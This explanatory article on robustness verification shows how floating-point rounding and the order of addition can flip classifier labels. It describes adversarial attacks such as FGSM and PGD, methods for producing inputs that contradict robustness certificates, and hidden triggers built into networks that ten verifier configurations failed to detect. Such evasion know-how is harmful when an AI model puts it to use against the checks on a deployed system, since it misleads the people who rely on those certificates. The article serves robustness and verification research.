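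## How these flips differ from adversarial perturbations

An ordinary adversarial attack leaves the machine and the model alone and changes only the input. Let k(x) be the class that a classifier predicts for an input x. An adversarial perturbation is a change d, no larger than a set bound ε, for which

k(x + d) ≠ k(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, which is usually either the largest change to any single number in the input or the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two inputs. A classifier is robust at x if no such d exists.

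In a flip caused by reordering, x stays fixed. If k_o(x) is the predicted class when the machine adds in order o, a flip is possible when the machine can produce two orders, o and o′, for which

k_o(x) ≠ k_o′(x).

One definition can cover both cases. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) treat a deployed network's output as the set of all results the machine could produce. The network is safe at x only if every possible result gives the same class for every input within ε. When ε is 0, this definition tests only whether reordering can change the class. Replacing the set with the single exact result makes it a test of ordinary robustness alone.

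Most attacks find d from the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the model's error changes with each input number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves the input back within the bound whenever a step leaves it. Shanmugavelu and colleagues used both on their graph network. At a strength of 0.1, FGSM reduced the average number of correctly classified papers from 405 to 340, and PGD reduced it to 301. Ordinary reordering changed none of these three averages.

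### Comparing an output error with an input change

Adversarial perturbations to photographs are commonly limited to 8/255, or about 0.031, per color value on a scale from 0 to 1. One fp32 ULP at 1.0 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 260,000 times smaller. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker changes the input, while rounding changes the output.

The gradient of the margin converts one into the other. It lists how much the margin changes per unit of change in each input number, so for small changes

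equivalent input change ≈ change in margin ÷ size of the gradient.

If the bound applies to each number separately, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the bound is on Euclidean distance, the size is the gradient's length. That length was 1 in the dot-product experiment, so the rounding error could be compared directly with the distance from the boundary.

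Suppose a small photograph has 3,072 color values and each changes the margin by 0.1 per unit. The L1 norm of the gradient is then about 307. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the direction that hurts the prediction lowers the margin by 9.6 logits, enough to reverse a confident prediction with a margin of 5. A rounding error of 10⁻⁵ in the margin is equivalent to moving every color value by 3 × 10⁻⁸, about a millionth of the attacker's bound. Even a bf16 error of 0.1 is equivalent to moving them by only about a hundredth of that bound. These numbers are invented, and a real network's gradient changes over a distance as large as 8/255, but the example shows why the same prediction can be safe from rounding and easy to attack.

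Much of the attacker's power comes from choosing the direction. If each color value instead moved by 8/255 up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the margin would typically change by only 0.17. In the graph network, random noise of strength 0.1 reduced the number of correctly classified papers by three, while PGD at the same strength reduced it by 104.

The widest regions of disagreement between a CPU and a GPU, at 100,000 ULPs, extend about 0.006 for a bright pixel, which is a fifth of 8/255. But Möller and colleagues measured them with random changes, and a change aimed at the boundary would leave the same region after a much shorter distance.

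In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for pairs of nearby inputs that were proven to get the same label in exact arithmetic but got different labels because of rounding. In fp32, the pairs were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart in Euclidean distance, while robustness tests of the same three networks use distances of 0.141 to 0.3. In fp16, the pairs were 0.0004 to 0.009 apart, so the largest distance was about a sixteenth of the smallest test distance. However, Murray's networks rounded every operation to fp16, and GPUs usually keep running totals in fp32, so rounding errors on GPUs should be smaller.

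### Aim, repetition and remedies

| | Adversarial perturbation | Flip from the order of addition |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the direction | An attacker, usually with the gradient | The scheduler, software, batch size or device |
| Possible new class | Often one that the attacker chooses | Only one that nearly ties with the winner |
| On another machine | The wrong label usually remains | The label may change back |
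| On repetition | The same wrong label | A different label only if the order changes |
| Remedy | Adversarial training, proofs of robustness | A fixed order, a longer number format, recomputing near-ties |

An adversarial input usually works on other machines because the attacker pushes it well past the decision boundary. Once the wrong class leads by more than 2e, rounding can't reverse the error, just as it can't reverse a confident correct prediction. Repeating the prediction therefore can't show whether an input is adversarial, and fixing the order of addition makes the wrong label repeatable without correcting it.

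The right kind of repetition for a flip depends on which of the four sources of variation caused it. The attackers in the previous section could choose the new class because they had first altered an input or a model to create the near-tie they wanted.

### Why adversarial training leaves the region in place

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. This moves the decision boundary away from the training examples but can't remove it. In exact arithmetic, a network's scores change continuously with its input, so any path between two inputs of different classes has a point where the two highest scores are equal, and near that point the label depends on rounding.

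In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) consider continuous networks that are robust for at least one input and don't give every input the same class. They prove that for any positive threshold, however small, such a network has an input whose smallest margin within distance ε is positive but below that threshold.

Rounding error can change the prediction within a distance of about 2e divided by the size of the margin's gradient on either side of the decision boundary. Robust classifiers tend to have small gradients, since these limit how much an input change affects the margin. For the same rounding error, a smaller gradient makes this region wider. Adversarial training could still make accidental flips rarer, but only if it left fewer ordinary inputs with nearly tied top classes.

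This is consistent with the limited effect of adversarial training against the attack by Möller and colleagues. They attribute that effect to the attack's first stage, which must reach the boundary before the attack can search for disagreements there.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Some adversarial attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so they stop just past the decision boundary. The wrong class then scores only slightly higher than the original one, and another machine may return the original label. A robustness test could therefore count the same image as an error on one machine and as correct on another.

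This seems to be uncommon in fp32, since Möller and colleagues tried such an attack and it rarely produced conflicting labels. One likely reason is that color values can change only in whole steps, which usually move the image too far past the decision boundary for rounding differences to change its label.

Attacked inputs can also be more sensitive to an order chosen to cause errors. In the graph network, the orders found by search made the model misclassify three more papers on unaltered inputs, 19 more after FGSM at a strength of 0.1 and 14 more after PGD at the same strength. The pattern is irregular, since the search found no harmful order after PGD at 0.001.

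### When rounding breaks a proof of robustness

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier assigns the same label to every input within a certain radius of x. Most such proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding in either the network's predictions or the certifier's calculations can invalidate them. An attacker can then use a permitted change to bring the input so close to the decision boundary that rounding changes the predicted label.

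Jia and Rinard did this with MIPVerify, a program designed to prove robustness or find a counterexample. They took 32 certified images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and darkened each one until MIPVerify only just certified it. The certificates covered changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Within that range, they found the image with the smallest margin, then added random noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until the label changed.

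They repeated this for five ways of computing the convolutions and found an image that contradicted the certificate in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method accounted for 32 of these, half of its 64 cases, compared with about a fifth of the cases for the other four methods. The darkening was important, since CROWN, a more conservative certifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

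Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked images without darkening them first. They found an adversarial image, then used a verifier to check whether the original was robust up to the distance between the two. For an ordinarily trained network, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%) as robust.

They also attacked linear classifiers, for which the certified radius is the distance to the boundary, |w · x + b| ÷ ‖w‖. On random classifiers the attack succeeded about half the time, but they had calculated the size of the input change in ordinary floating point, which can underestimate it. When they used an upper bound on the true size instead, the success rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers of handwritten digits, the highest rate fell from 23% to 0.16%. They didn't use the upper bound for neural networks, so part of the 15.8%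 may come from mismeasured distances.

The proposed remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

Randomized smoothing, another way to certify a classifier, has a different weakness. It adds random noise to an input many times, takes a majority vote of the resulting labels, and calculates a certified radius from the size of the majority. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that takes one number x and checks whether

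(x − a) + a = x, where a = 210/255.

The check always passes in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the result depends on the last bits of x. Almost all noisy copies of a passed, so smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a. Only 46% of noisy copies of 0 passed, so the vote at 0 went to the other class, even though 0 is 0.82 from a and therefore within the certified radius.

Voráček and Hein extended the idea to CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two. Their classifier had a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, but each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier was built to detect the rounding that occurs when noise is added to a number, so the order of addition plays no part in this failure. They also developed a sound version of smoothing that adds almost no overhead for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the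 same certificates as the unsound version.

### What verification tools have done since

Many verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations, but that doesn't guarantee anything about a network that adds numbers in a different order. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on networks with a hidden trigger. In one of these networks, a neuron adds 512 ones, then a huge number ω, then −ω. Adding in that order gives 512. If ω comes first, rounding removes every 1 that follows and the total is 0, so the network misclassifies almost every input.

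All ten configurations missed this trigger and another that responded to the number format. The 512-ones trigger never fired in the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size that the researchers tried, because very few orders set it off. A more sensitive version fired in one combination, and six of the ten configurations missed it. According to Szász and colleagues, one type of analysis would be sound if it followed the deployed network's exact order, precision and rounding rules. That requires a deterministic deployment.

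Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems based on neural networks. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems and incorrect ones on 3%.

Murray's method is more practical for small networks. It certifies an input if, for every rival class,

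m > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

Here m is the computed margin over that rival, and L is the most the exact margin can change per unit of input distance. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. Both come from a standard rounding-error bound that holds for any order of addition, although the computer-checked proof fixes one order.

| Test images | Certified in exact arithmetic | Certified with fp32 rounding | Same, after measuring an fp64 run |
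|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The method also provides a guarantee against reordering alone. When ε is 0, E₁ and E₂ are equal, so the condition becomes m > 2E₁. Any image certified at a larger radius also meets this condition. So for at least 95.5% of the MNIST images and 18.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, no order of addition in standard fp32 arithmetic can change the label. The guarantee does not cover special GPU kernels that round differently.

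### Does rounding belong in robustness tests?

Shanmugavelu and colleagues argue that testing one GPU configuration is not enough and that verification tools should include their search for harmful orders. Jia and Rinard make a similar argument about robustness certificates. They reject proving robustness for a bound of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because a network's design can make the effect of rounding much larger than any such margin.

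Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in fp32 it greatly magnifies the rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a certifier working in exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found images that contradicted 24 of those certificates. The same alteration invalidated at least 370 certificates for CIFAR-10.

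The argument for ignoring rounding relies on results from unmodified models. Murray ran the same search on the three original networks and found no contradicting image for any certified test image. Voráček and Hein also found no substantial difference for ordinary classifiers, though they point out that a lack of counterexamples proves nothing.

Leaving out rounding is reasonable for an average robustness score in fp32. PGD reduced the number of papers the graph network classified correctly by 104, while ordinary reordering reduced it by less than one. A certificate must meet a higher standard, because a single contradicting input makes it false and an attacker may search for one. It should therefore account for rounding, especially if the model comes from someone else. This is not yet practical in fp16 for networks of the size Murray tested, since neither Murray's method nor GPUPoly, an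 older verifier that accounts for rounding, certified a single image.
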